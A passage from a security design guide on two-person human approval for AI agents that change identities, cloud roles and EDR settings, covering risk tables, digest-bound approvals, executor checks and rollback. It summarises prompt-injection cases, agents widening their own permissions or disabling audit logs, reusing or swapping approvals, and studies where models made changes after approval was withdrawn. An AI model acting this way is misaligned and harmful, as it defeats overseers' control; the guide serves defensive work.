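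| Entra ID | Create a Conditional Access policy in report-only mode | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Automatic | It blocks nobody |
| Entra ID | Permanently delete an ordinary user | 1, 3, 1, 1 | One approver | Nobody can restore the account, but the loss is small |
| Entra ID | Loosen or delete a sign-in policy in force | 3, 3, 2, 1 | Two approvers | Stolen passwords may start to work across the company |
| Entra ID | Give the agent's own identity another role | 1, 3, 3, 3 | Never | The agent would be widening its own limits |
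| AWS | Correct the cost-centre tag on a server | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Automatic | It affects bookkeeping, if no policy depends on the tag |
| AWS or Google Cloud | Let one role read one ordinary storage bucket | 1, 2, 2, 1 | One approver | Staff can withdraw the access, though not what someone has already read |
| AWS or Google Cloud | Attach AdministratorAccess, or Google's Owner role | 1, 3, 3, 1 | Two approvers | The holder can do almost anything in the account or project |
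| AWS or Google Cloud | Switch off or delete the audit logs | 3, 3, 1, 3 | Never | Investigators could no longer see what the agent did |
| EDR | Isolate one employee's laptop for an hour | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Automatic | The isolation ends by itself |
| EDR | Exclude one known file on one server | 1, 2, 1, 2 | One approver | The blind spot is small |
| EDR | Exclude a folder on every server | 3, 3, 1, 3 | Two approvers | Malware in that folder would raise no alert anywhere |
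| EDR | Run a command on a domain controller | 1, 3, 3, 3 | Two approvers | The command could create an administrator or disable detection |

Making someone a Global Administrator in Entra ID belongs with adding one to Domain Admins, since both give away the whole organisation.

Some of these levels differ from published advice. NHI Mgmt Group, summarising a post by the security vendor Scramble ID, recommends two approvers for all password and factor resets. That makes sense for administrators, and Okta's list also specifically includes super administrators' resets. For clerks it looks excessive, because help desks make these resets all day, and one approver who phones the clerk will learn more than two who only read the ticket. The table is stricter than Microsoft about sign-in policies in force, which Microsoft's Conditional Access agent can change with one administrator's approval. It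 is also stricter than the Australian Signals Directorate about deleting logs, which the agency would let an agent do once a human approves the request.

EDR entries need some care because vendors add their own layer of protection. Tamper protection in Microsoft Defender blocks changes to certain security settings on a machine and, under some conditions, to exclusions. Administrators can exempt chosen devices from tamper protection. Whoever controls an exempt device can then make changes that would have been blocked, even though the exemption itself adds no exclusion and raises no alert. An exemption should therefore have the same approval level as an exclusion of the same size. Troubleshooting mode is safer because, according to Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection*, it lifts the protection on a device temporarily, and changes to the protected settings revert when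 it ends. An agent that needs to test whether the antivirus is slowing a database should request that mode instead of a permanent exclusion.

### Removing access and granting it

Removing access usually does less harm than granting it, but some removals are dangerous enough to need review too. Deleting a rule that requires a second factor makes it easier for attackers to sign in. Deleting administrators' accounts can lock out the people who would respond to an attack, as happened at the sabotaged gas supplier.

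An automatic AWS check can help decide which policy edits need human approval. *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how it compares an edited policy with the existing version and highlights any part that grants new access. In an example from AWS, the new policy permits the same actions as the old one but lacks a condition, so it fails the check. If that condition had limited the actions to the office network, removing it would allow them from anywhere, even though the edit only deletes a line. An approval gate can run the check on every policy edit and send failures to human approvers. AWS charges a small fee per check.

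The check can't detect access granted through another system. When an agent adds someone to "cloud-admins" in Active Directory, no AWS policy changes, so the check has nothing to compare.

Removing access can also hurt someone who never took part in the request. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The stakes were small, but an agent told to free up software licences could similarly remove colleagues' accounts.

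### Small steps, large batches and long chains

An agent can give a role twenty individually harmless permissions over two months, each with one approver's consent, and so create an administrator role that nobody agreed to. A gate can prevent this by comparing each change with the last version that two people reviewed, instead of with the previous version. AWS's check supports this because it accepts any two policies. When the accumulated difference reaches a 3 for power, the next request goes to two approvers, however small it is. South suggests a cruder limit that works in any system, a credential that expires after a fixed number of operations.

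A sensible threshold for batches is the number of changes that staff could reverse by hand in about an hour. If the help desk can restore 25 accounts in that time, disabling a 26th should need two approvers. The count must cover a rolling period, such as a day, and include all the organisation's agents. Otherwise, one agent could disable 300 accounts in 300 separate requests, or twelve agents could disable 25 each, without a second approver. For the most powerful accounts, even a single change should need two approvers.

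Chains across systems are harder to score because the dangerous effect may appear two systems away from the change. *Getting Started with BHE — Part 2* (2025), by the security company SpecterOps, offers a useful concept, Tier Zero, for the assets that control an organisation's identities. These include domain controllers and anything that can control them. For example, if a company manages its domain controllers through Microsoft's SCCM, a tool for installing software on many machines, SpecterOps counts SCCM as Tier Zero too, because whoever controls it can run code on the domain controllers. In SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero — Part 2* (2023), a container, or directory folder, is Tier Zero if it holds any Tier Zero asset.

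An organisation can extend this map to its cloud and EDR systems by asking what the holder of each group, role and stored key could control next. In the invented company, "cloud-admins" would get a Tier Zero label, and the gate would send every membership change to two approvers without working out the chain again. The map goes out of date whenever someone adds a connection, so adding one should count as a change that affects power.

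Labels don't help when the agent builds a new chain as it goes. It might create an account, add it to an ordinary group, and then request a cloud role for that group. If the gate checks each request alone, only the last looks serious, and the approvers may not know that the agent created the group's newest member an hour earlier. The agent should therefore submit related changes as one plan, which needs the approval level of its most serious step. A compromised agent may leave a step out, so approvers should also see the agent's recent changes to the same accounts and groups.

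### Accounts that run programs

Programs use many of the accounts in a directory. A billing system may sign in as "j.harris" because an engineer of that name set it up years ago, and the name doesn't show that the account now belongs to a program. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* describes a hypothetical case in which an agent sees suspicious activity on an administrator's account, disables the account and ends its sessions. Nobody learns until afterward that an important business integration depended on it.

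Disabling an employee's account scores 1 for reach, but disabling an account used by a program may stop payroll. The agent can't be trusted to tell the two apart by name, so the organisation needs people to maintain a register of program accounts. An account may belong in the register if it has no matching personnel record or signs in every five minutes through the night. Until somebody has classified an account, the gate should raise any request to disable it by one level, unless the request is for containment that the organisation has authorised in advance.

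### When a cheaper safeguard is enough

Narrower permissions are the best substitute for a second approver, because no one has to review an action the agent can't take. They work whenever the agent can do its task without that action. For example, a help desk agent that resets clerks' passwords can have a credential that works only on clerks' accounts. Narrowing permissions isn't enough when the task itself requires powerful ones, as with an agent that manages administrators' access.

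A second agent works best as a reviewer when the question has a definite answer, such as whether the account in the request matches the one in the ticket. Ordinary software is often even better for these questions. For example, AWS has a check that confirms a policy does not grant a named permission, and AWS suggests using it to keep out policies that would disable Security Hub, its service for collecting security alerts. Persuasive text can sway a second agent but not a fixed check like this. Either may be enough for routine requests, but a human reviewer is needed when checking a request involves something like phoning a contractor's manager.

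Another option is to announce a change and make it after a delay unless somebody objects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives users a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel medium-risk actions. That is enough for someone watching an agent draft emails, but an administrator may be away from their desk and needs hours. The weakness is that silence counts as consent, so an attacker can file a request when nobody is likely to see it, such as early on a Sunday morning. A delay with a veto is good enough for changes that would otherwise need one approver, can wait a day and affect people who will notice the announcement. It is a poor fit for anything that scores 3 for power.

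In a staged rollout, the agent changes ten machines before it changes a thousand. This catches mistakes that break things. If a new sign-in policy locks people out, the first users affected will call the help desk. Excessive permissions and detection exclusions break nothing, so the first stage will show no problems and the agent will continue. Staging is therefore enough for reversible settings with visible effects, but it will rarely catch the changes an intruder would want.

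Rollback deserves more trust than staging if staff have tested it, and much less if they haven't. Entra ID keeps most deleted objects for 30 days, and an administrator can restore one with the same identifier and all its group memberships. An agent can therefore safely delete an unused account, but emptying the recycle bin is a separate action with a higher score. Software for agents rarely offers anything comparable. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Even fewer included a way to undo an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion.

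*Parallax* (2026) has the system save its state before any destructive action, but acknowledges that this can't undo effects on outside services. It would require human approval for actions with those effects. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps before the action runs, so an approver can inspect them along with the request, which would help them notice when a proposed change can't be reversed.

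Even a perfect rollback restores only the settings and doesn't remove any other access an intruder has created. A tested rollback can therefore replace the second approver for changes where the risk is a mistake that affects many people, but not for changes that give someone more privileges or stop security software from detecting attacks.

### What the reviews cost

Suppose an organisation's agents make 400 write actions a week and a careful review takes six minutes. If every action needs two approvers, the reviews take 400 × 2 × 6 = 4,800 minutes a week, or 80 staff hours, which is two full-time jobs. If 5 percent of the actions need two approvers, those reviews take 4 hours, and each extra percentage point adds 48 minutes.

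| Share needing two approvers | Actions a week | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 20 | 4 |
| 10% | 40 | 8 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 200 | 40 |
| 100% | 400 | 80 |

If 5 percent of actions needed two approvers and ten people shared the work equally, each would read four requests a week. If every action needed two, each person would read 80 a week, and many would start to approve by reflex. Requiring one approver for a further 20 percent of actions would add 8 hours a week to the 4 hours needed for the 5 percent, for a total of 12.

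Six minutes is probably too low for the requests that need two approvers, since tracing what a group controls takes longer than checking a name. At 15 minutes per approver, the 20 requests take 10 hours instead of 4. The share of actions that need two approvers still matters more than the minutes spent on each, and one decision about a common action can change that share greatly. Say the 400 actions include 60 factor resets for ordinary employees. With one approver each, the resets take 6 hours. If the organisation requires two, the share rises from 5 to 20 percent and the resets take 12 hours, most of which goes to confirming that employees have new phones.

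When the total is more than the approvers can manage, it is better to narrow the agent's permissions, or find out why it makes so many serious requests, than to save time by lowering the level of a dangerous action. A company whose agents ask for administrator rights 20 times a week probably has roles that don't match the work its staff do, and redesigning those roles would remove most of the requests.

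## Making sure that the approved change is the one that runs

Careful reading is wasted if the system then runs something other than what the approvers read. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories about such flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product ran. For example, one product showed the user a command without some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval and the product went ahead anyway. For example, a product might run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it.

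An approval for a change to a login system should cover one exact text of the change, and any later edit should void the approval.

### The path of one request

At the invented company, members of the "cloud-admins" group in Active Directory can take on an administrator role in AWS. A contractor needs that role for a few days to move a database, so the help desk's AI agent requests it.

The agent submits a typed request, a form with fixed fields. It picks an operation from a short list, such as "add a member to a group", and identifies the group and the account. It can't send a free-form command, so the policy gate doesn't have to predict what a line of code would do. The gate itself looks up the group and the account in the directory, records their current state and scores the change. Microsoft has published a specification for such gates with four possible verdicts: allow, warn, deny and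 escalate. A warning is of little use here because the change may take effect before anyone reads it. This request would give someone administrator rights, so the gate escalates it and holds it until two people approve.

The gate stores its own copy of the request and computes a digest from it, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the request. Two approvers then read the request on a page that the agent can't write to, and each signs the digest with a passkey, a private key kept on a phone or security key. Ordinary passkeys can already do this. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agent logins, the approver's unmodified device signs a digest in place of the random number it would sign at a normal login.

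Once both signatures are in, the executor fetches the stored request, checks everything again and makes the change with its own credential. It reads the group back from the directory to confirm the result, then writes the outcome to the record. The executor tells the agent only whether the request succeeded.

### What each component may hold

| Component | May hold | Must not hold |
|---|---|---|
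| Agent | A login for submitting requests and following their progress | Any credential that can change the directory, the cloud or the EDR console; any approver's key |
| Policy gate | The rules, the stored requests and permission to read the systems concerned | Any credential that can change those systems; any approver's private key |
| Approver's device | That approver's private key | The executor's credential |
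| Executor | The privileged credential for one system; the approvers' public keys | A language model; any power to approve requests or edit the rules |
| Record | Requests, approvals, refusals and results | Any function for editing or deleting entries |

The design fails if the agent holds the privileged credential, because the agent can then make the change without approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why this was less of a problem before agents. The engineer who approved a code change on GitHub typically also held the login that merged it. With an agent, a human may be the one who approves, but the agent's process already holds the login and can merge without that approval. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's credentials.

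Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes a demonstration that avoids this. A security analyst logged in with a second factor and asked an agent to investigate a server. The agent received a token that named both the analyst and itself, and Okta's software then issued a short-lived certificate for that one session. A gateway was the only network route to the server, and the agent never held a credential it could read. The sequence took 37 seconds. Nobody approved the agent's individual commands, so the demonstration covers only the handling of credentials. South suggests that a gateway can also work with older systems that have no support for agents, by exchanging the agent's token for the plain key those systems require.

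Once the executor holds the credential, it becomes the obvious target for attackers. Anyone who takes it over can skip the approvals, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their guarantee fails if an attacker controls any trusted component. The executor should therefore be a small, simple program that accepts only typed requests. It is also better to use separate executors for the directory, the cloud and the EDR console, so that one stolen credential doesn't give access to all three. Each executor should verify the approvers' signatures itself, because otherwise an attacker who controls the gate could declare a request approved.

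### A sample request

| Field | Sample value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4127 | Gate |
| Agent and sponsor | helpdesk-agent-2, for L. Brandt | Gate, from the agent's login |
| Operation | Add a member to a group | Agent |
| Target group | Identifier 7c1f-e2 ("cloud-admins") | Agent; the gate looks up the name |
| Account to add | Identifier 93ab-04 ("m.okafor") | Agent; the gate looks up the name |
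| State before | Six listed members, without m.okafor; the group confers the administrator role in one AWS account | Gate, from the directory and AWS |
| State after | The same six members and m.okafor; the same role | Gate |
| Reason | "Needs access to move the customer database" | Agent, marked as unverified |
| Evidence | Ticket 88213 as it stood at 10:02; a contract that runs to 18 December | Gate, from the ticket system and personnel records |
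| Approval expires | 8 December 2026, 14:00 | Gate |
| Access ends | 11 December 2026, 18:00 | Agent |
| Rollback step | Remove m.okafor from the group, end the account's Okta and AWS sessions, list everything it created | Gate, from a template |
| Version of the rules | 31 | Gate |

The request uses identifiers because names can be reused. Someone could delete the account "m.okafor" while the request waits and create another with the same name, but the new account would have a different identifier. The rollback step includes ending sessions because a person who has already taken on the AWS role can keep using it for a while after leaving the group.

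Approvers need to see these fields, and the agent must not be able to write the page that shows them. South recommends a login standard, CIBA, that sends approval requests to a person's phone and lets the agent attach a message explaining the action. The message helps an approver who has forgotten the task, but it will be misleading if the agent has been misled. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe a compromised agent that emails a report to its user's boss and blind-copies an outsider. The agent's description of the email is accurate except that it omits the blind copy. The researchers showed this case to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they read the agent's description and refused it when they read a card that trusted software had generated from the actual request. Across all the attacks in the test, the card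 raised the share caught from 30 to 98 percent. It also led the models to refuse 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No humans took part, so the result is little evidence of how often a tired administrator would notice the extra recipient.

The digest has a precedent in European payment rules. When someone approves a remote payment, the approval code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either voids the code. Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to every field that affects what runs. Their software first puts the request into a standard format, so that a stray space or a different field order doesn't change the digest.

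When an approver uses a passkey, the device signs the digest without displaying the request behind it. An attacker who controlled the approval page could therefore show both approvers a harmless request and collect their signatures on another. When Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with an automated proof tool, the design's guarantee that a human approved the change failed once they dropped the assumption that the page can be trusted. The server behind the page should therefore have as much protection as the executor.

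### What the executor checks

```
run(request_number):
    request = stored_copy(request_number)    # never the agent's copy
    d = digest(request)

    people = empty set
    for each approval of request_number:
        if the signature is valid
           and approval.digest == d
           and the approver has not withdrawn it
           and the approver is eligible now:
               add the approver's personnel number to people

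    if size(people) < 2:                     refuse
    if now > request.approval_expires:       refuse
    if rules.version != request.rules:       refuse
    if not mark_used(request_number):        refuse    # succeeds once only
    if read_state(request.targets) != request.state_before:

refuse

    apply(request.change, key = request_number)
    read the state again and record the result
```

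**The executor checks that two eligible people approved the change.** It counts approvers by personnel number because one administrator may have two accounts or two passkeys. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested software that requires signatures from several people. The software rejected all 1,000 attempts to meet a threshold of two by counting one key twice, but a check on keys alone would still accept one person with two registered keys. The executor also looks up who may approve when it runs the change, so an approval doesn't count if the approver left the company an hour earlier.

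**Matching digest.** This check stops a change that someone edited after approval. If the agent, or an intruder in the gate's database, replaces m.okafor's identifier with another, the signatures no longer match. It also stops a subtler fault that Santos-Grueiro calls evidence pooling. Suppose one approver signs on Monday, the group's membership changes overnight, and the agent files the request again. The other approver signs the new version on Tuesday. The system now has two genuine signatures, each on a different version of the request.

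Many of the frameworks that developers use to build agents do not bind approvals this tightly. Kodathala and colleagues could measure how tightly approvals were bound in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the person had approved. One did so unless someone edited its stored session data. The other four let another party, or other code, change the action's details after the approval. A developer who switches on a framework's "pause for approval" feature therefore can't assume that only the approved action will run.

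**Deadline, withdrawal and rules.** An approval for Tuesday's database work should not be usable long afterwards. An approver may also learn something new and withdraw the approval. Agents can't be trusted to notice such changes. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, someone withdrew an approval or changed a condition it depended on while an agent was working. When the agents were not notified, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still made the unauthorised change in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25. When they were notified, the numbers fell to 0 and 1. The version of the rules matters too, because the rules can change while an action is waiting to run. In one of the 17 advisories, a product ran a queued action even though its owner had tightened the policy in the meantime.

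**Unchanged target.** The approvers agreed to the change based on the situation at the time. If a colleague connects "cloud-admins" to a second AWS account while the request waits, membership in the group will grant far more access. The group's directory entry would look the same, so the sample request also records what the group confers in AWS. An organisation has to choose carefully which facts the executor compares before making the change. Comparing the full list of members makes sense for a group of six administrators. In a group of 4,000 employees, the list changes all day and comparing it would block nearly every request, so the executor should compare only the account's own membership and what the group confers.

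Ideally, the check and the change happen in one indivisible operation. Santos-Grueiro achieves this across separate services with a permit that covers one exact change, works once and expires quickly. The system that makes the change uses up the permit as it writes. The permit can stay valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the original approval. Active Directory and most administration consoles don't accept permits like this, so the executor has to check a fraction of a second before it writes. The company can remove most of the risk that the group changes in between by making the executor the only account with permission to edit it.

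**Each approval can be used only once.** Suppose the executor adds m.okafor to the group, and an hour later a security analyst sees something odd and removes the account from it. The group is now as it was before the request, the signatures are genuine and the deadline hasn't passed, so every other check would let the agent run the old approval again and put the account back. Only the executor's mark showing that the approval has already been used prevents this.

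### When the agent asks again

When a network connection fails and an agent gets no answer, it often tries again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan et al., 2026) reports 10,152 runs in which the result of a high-risk action was uncertain. Agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8 percent of these runs, and in 58 percent of those where the confirmation was lost. Some approval systems respond by issuing a new token based on the original approval, so the change runs twice even though each token works only once.

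Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping one lasting record for each human decision, however many tokens or requests follow from it. In the design here, the gate would answer a repeated request with the status of number 4127. The executor also labels the change with that number, so a target system that supports such labels can recognise a repeat and return the earlier result. If the target doesn't support them, the record can limit how often the executor starts a change but can't guarantee that the change takes effect only once. This hardly matters for a group membership, since adding a member a second time changes nothing, but a second wipe command could erase a laptop that staff had just rebuilt.

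If the system crashes after marking the approval as used but before recording the result, the outcome is unknown. The executor should then check the target's current state before doing anything else. If the change failed, Bindschaedler and colleagues would have the system retry with the same label. If the change went through but the record is missing, they would block further actions on that target or ask for a new review.

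The finished record should hold both signatures, the result, and the request as the approvers saw it. A log entry that reads only "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved. IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a portable format for signed approvals, which would let an outside auditor examine one without relying on the company's systems.

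### Jing's test of a complete system

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026), an independent researcher, built and measured a system much like this one. It puts four components between an agent and a Windows computer: a planner that drafts actions, a policy gate, an executor, and an auditor that reviews the record on a schedule. The gate accepts typed requests and ordinary command lines. It can allow an action, deny it or ask a human, and it treats silence as a refusal.

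The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to tamper with or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate breakdowns, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system, from direct execution to the full deployed version. The main measure is how many of the disguised attacks got through, excluding five that could never have run.

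| Variant | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, no controls | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% |
| The full set of components | 30.8% |
| The same, with the operating system's sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox is an operating system feature that limits which files a program can write to, whatever the gate has decided. It accounts for all of the last drop, from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, so the approval design should not be credited with the final figure. The nearest equivalent in a directory is the permissions on the executor's credential. If an executor only edits groups, the directory should refuse anything else it attempts. Okta's demonstration had a similar safeguard. After a few attempts, the tester persuaded the model to try to inspect a running program's memory, but the server's own permission rules blocked it.

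The 7.7 percent figure comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. Jing also ran attacks on the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6 percent) took effect. The two rates are close by coincidence. For those 66 attacks, the model had predicted a success rate of 3.0 percent, and none of the attacks it predicted would succeed were among the five that did.

The deployed system also refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1 percent. (The uncorrected figure was 20.4 percent, because the model of the sandbox had treated some read-only tasks as writes.) The gate refused none of them, but the sandbox refused six because it allowed writing to fewer places than the gate did. A company could easily make the same mistake with a directory, and two people would then waste their time approving a change that the executor's credential can't make. Whoever edits the gate's rules should check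 them against the executor's permissions.

For comparison, Jing tested three language models that were simply told to seek approval before anything dangerous, with each model judging 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. That figure, like the attack figures in the table, counts a request for approval as though the agent had approved the operation itself. This is reasonable for an agent running alone but too harsh where a real approver would answer. Even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 49 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. An instruction in a prompt is therefore too unreliable to serve as the approval rule for administrator accounts.

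The faults in Jing's own code are probably the most useful results for anyone building such a system. An early version computed its digest from the description of the action, not from the file that the executor would run, so an agent could get approval, swap the file and run the replacement. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. After Jing had the executor recompute the file's digest just before running it, none of the seven swaps worked, and the share of tampering cases that the system blocked rose from 61.3 to 90.3 percent. For a directory change, the system should compute the digest from the exact identifiers and values that the executor will send, because a digest of the ticket or of a summary would let an agent change them after approval.

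A later version blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval. It blocked all of them once each approval was limited to a single use. The executor now records that use itself, so a failure elsewhere can't leave a used approval open. The fault was easy to miss because a reused approval produced an ordinary entry in the results. Jing found it by running a used approval again. Two other faults made the system lose log records and refuse valid requests, and the refusals made it look stricter than it was. Reviewing the design had not revealed any of the four faults.

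It is uncertain how far these findings apply to Okta or Active Directory. Jing tested operating system commands on one Windows machine but did not test identity interfaces, where the gate has a narrower range of possible actions to check but a single action can affect the whole company. No experiment involved two approvers or any human approvers, and Jing excluded agents that collude. The findings on binding and reuse should still hold, because they concern how software stores and checks an approval, which works the same way whether the change is to a file or a group.

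### Changes with several steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the approver knows the earlier steps. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor a report containing only summary totals, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy in the raw invoices. When the agent asks to send the report, the request seems fine because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal.

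One study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. People approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests when shown a short description, and 43.3 percent when shown the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps reduced this to 32.5 percent, and adding a sentence stating the combined effect reduced it to 24.2 percent. The last improvement was 10 requests out of 120 and could be due to chance. The added sentence also made no difference when the problem ran through several intermediate steps. People took about twice as long with the fullest screen as with the short description (33 seconds against 16) and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. Showing people more of the history clearly helped, but not enough to rely on, although trained administrators may do better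 than these volunteers, who were recruited through social media.

For a change that crosses systems, the approvers should therefore sign one digest of the whole plan. The digest covers every step, the order of the steps, how to undo each one, and a statement of their combined effect written by the gate. Software can get that statement wrong too. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply such statements, and in a separate test it detected 89.2 percent of violations. A reviewer gets no help from it with the violations it misses.

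Suppose the company decides that its contractor should have a narrower role than administrator. The plan might look like this.

| Step | System | Change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active Directory | Create an account for the contractor, disabled for now | Delete the account |
| 2 | AWS | Create a role that can use only the two databases | Delete the role |
| 3 | Okta | Let members of the empty group "db-move" use the role | Remove the link |
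| 4 | EDR | Exclude one database folder on the new server until Sunday | Remove the exclusion |
| 5 | Active Directory | Add the account to "db-move" and enable it | Disable the account, end its sessions, remove it from the group |

Each executor verifies both signatures on the plan but runs only its own system's steps, once each. No step starts until the record shows that the previous one has finished. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) uses this strict order to prevent changes from taking effect out of sequence. Other agents can still interfere. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents working at the same time leave half-finished changes and overwrite newer data with older. The gate should therefore hold any other request that touches the same accounts, groups or roles until the plan ends.

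Suppose step three fails because Okta doesn't respond. Step four must not start. The Okta executor checks whether the link exists, since the change may have gone through and only the reply got lost. If it exists and matches the plan, the plan continues. If it doesn't, the executor keeps trying until the approval expires. After that, the executors undo the completed steps in reverse order, deleting the AWS role and then the disabled account. Nobody has gained any access, because the plan enables the account last. If the agent had put step five first, the failure would have left a working account with incomplete permissions.

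This method is called the saga pattern, and *POLAR* traces it to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on long database transactions. In some recent agent systems, a language model writes the undo steps during planning. For identity changes, tested templates in the gate seem safer, because a misled agent could otherwise hide a harmful change among the undo steps. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with limited permissions, would treat any undo step as a protected operation that needs its own authorisation. The two signatures on the plan can supply that authorisation, provided the executor checks that the target hasn't changed since the plan modified it. If a colleague has started using the new AWS role for something else, deleting it could break that work, so a person should decide whether to delete it.

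*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for steps that cannot be undone. These steps should come as late as possible in a plan, because the system cannot be returned to its starting state once one has run.

The executors should not undo completed steps when a plan fails partway through removing an intruder's access. If they end the intruder's sessions and disable the account but fail at the third step, undoing those steps would re-enable the account. The completed steps should stay in place while someone finishes the rest by hand. The plan has to specify whether a failure means undoing the completed steps or stopping, so that the approvers know before they sign.

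## Setting up two-person approval in current products

Few organisations will build a gate and an executor from scratch, because many of the products their agents work on already have an approval feature. These features differ in which changes they hold for approval, how many people must approve and whether they cover changes made by software. Most suit an administrator who needs a colleague's consent, so they usually require only one approval.

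### Approving a change or approving access

Some approval features block a specific change, such as wiping a laptop, until someone approves it, and the approval covers only that change. Others block access to a powerful role until someone approves it for a limited time, such as two hours, during which the requester can do anything the role allows.

In TEAM, a sample application that AWS publishes for its customers, an approver decides on requests for temporary access. According to AWS's *Solution workflow*, the requester picks an AWS account and a set of permissions, then enters a start time, a duration and a reason. If an approver accepts, the requester can open sessions during that period and take any action the permissions allow. AWS logs the actions, and the approver can read the log afterwards. A session that starts just before the end of the approved period can outlast it, so AWS suggests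 limiting each session to an hour.

This is often the right kind of approval for a human engineer. Someone repairing a broken system can't list her commands in advance, and a sentence in a log file is unlikely to change what she came to do, though it can easily change what an agent does. Suppose two people approve an hour of administrator access so that an agent can move a database. Ten minutes in, the agent reads a planted instruction and creates a new administrator account. Both approvals are genuine, and they allow the new account as well as the move. An agent that makes one change every two seconds could make 1,800 in that hour.

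A second approver does little about this, since both people approve a reason without seeing the actions. A narrower role helps more. A misled agent can do little harm if its role lasts ten minutes and can only add members to one ordinary group.

By contrast, the earlier request to give a person access, by adding m.okafor to "cloud-admins", specifies one account, one group and an end date, so the approvers can review the whole change. They still have to trust m.okafor with the role, as they would any administrator.

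### Setting up Intune

Intune's Multi Admin Approval holds back individual changes. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists what it can protect:

- app deployments, though not app protection policies
- compliance policies, and configuration policies made in Intune's settings catalog
- the wipe, retire and delete commands for devices
- Intune's own administrator roles
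- scripts for Windows devices
- device categories
- the approval policies themselves

In March 2026, during a question-and-answer session on Microsoft's community site, a customer pointed out that no approval policy covered Autopilot reset, which returns a Windows laptop to a clean, ready-to-use state. The customer argued that resetting laptops in bulk could do as much damage as wiping them. A Microsoft employee thanked the customer for the feedback, but Autopilot reset is still not among the device commands on Microsoft's list.

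To switch the feature on, an administrator creates an access policy for one type of resource and chooses a group of approvers. Someone using a second administrator account approves the policy, and the first administrator then selects "Complete". Most problems come from the approver group, which must be a security group because Intune silently fails to recognise the members of other kinds. The group must also have an Intune role, or Intune will periodically remove its members.

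In guidance on securing Intune, Microsoft (2026) recommends requiring approval first for role management and device wipes, then for changes that affect authentication, compliance or large numbers of users. Once the policy for roles is active, every role change needs approval, including the role assignment that approvers need, so an administrator who turns it on too early can block the whole feature. It is safer to set up the other policies and check that approvals work before turning on the one for roles.

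The roles policy is still worth having, because attackers who take over one administrator account often create another, as they reportedly did at Stryker. But it doesn't fully protect the approver group. The group's membership is managed in Entra ID, so someone who can edit the group there can probably add an approver without any approval in Intune. The company should guard that group as closely as Domain Admins.

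When the feature is on, an administrator makes a change in the usual way and enters a business justification. Intune holds the change until an approver reviews the request and accepts or rejects it. After approval, Intune makes the change only when the original requester selects "Complete". A request expires after three days without progress. Intune doesn't allow a new request for an object that already has one pending. It doesn't notify anyone about requests, so the requester has to phone or message an approver.

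Intune requires only one approval, even when the requester is a Global Administrator. The approval must come from a different account, so an administrator with two accounts could request a change from one and approve it from the other if that account is in the approver group.

### Intune's 2026 change for automation

Until June 2026, an agent with its own credential could have bypassed Intune's approval requirement. Patch My PC, a company whose software deploys updates through Intune, explains that approval used to cover changes made with an administrator's login, either in the console or through Microsoft Graph, Intune's programming interface, but not changes made by programs that signed in with their own credentials. Microsoft's March guidance describes approval as covering actions through Intune's interfaces, but at the time this was true only for signed-in administrators.

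Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, dates the change to Intune's June release and calls the earlier behaviour a real gap, because an attacker who took over one program's credential could bypass the protection. Intune now holds changes from programs too, if the company has an approval policy for that type of resource. Microsoft describes four steps:

1. The program sends the change with a short justification.
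2. Intune holds the change and returns an error, "ApprovalRequired", with an approval code.
3. A human administrator approves the request in the admin centre. The program can check the status but can't approve anything.
4. The program sends the original request again with the approval code, and Intune makes the change.

The error in step two is a 403, which normally means that the sender lacks permission. Reinhard warns administrators not to respond by replacing certificates or adding permissions. An agent could misread the error too and start looking for another credential, so its tools should report it as "waiting for approval".

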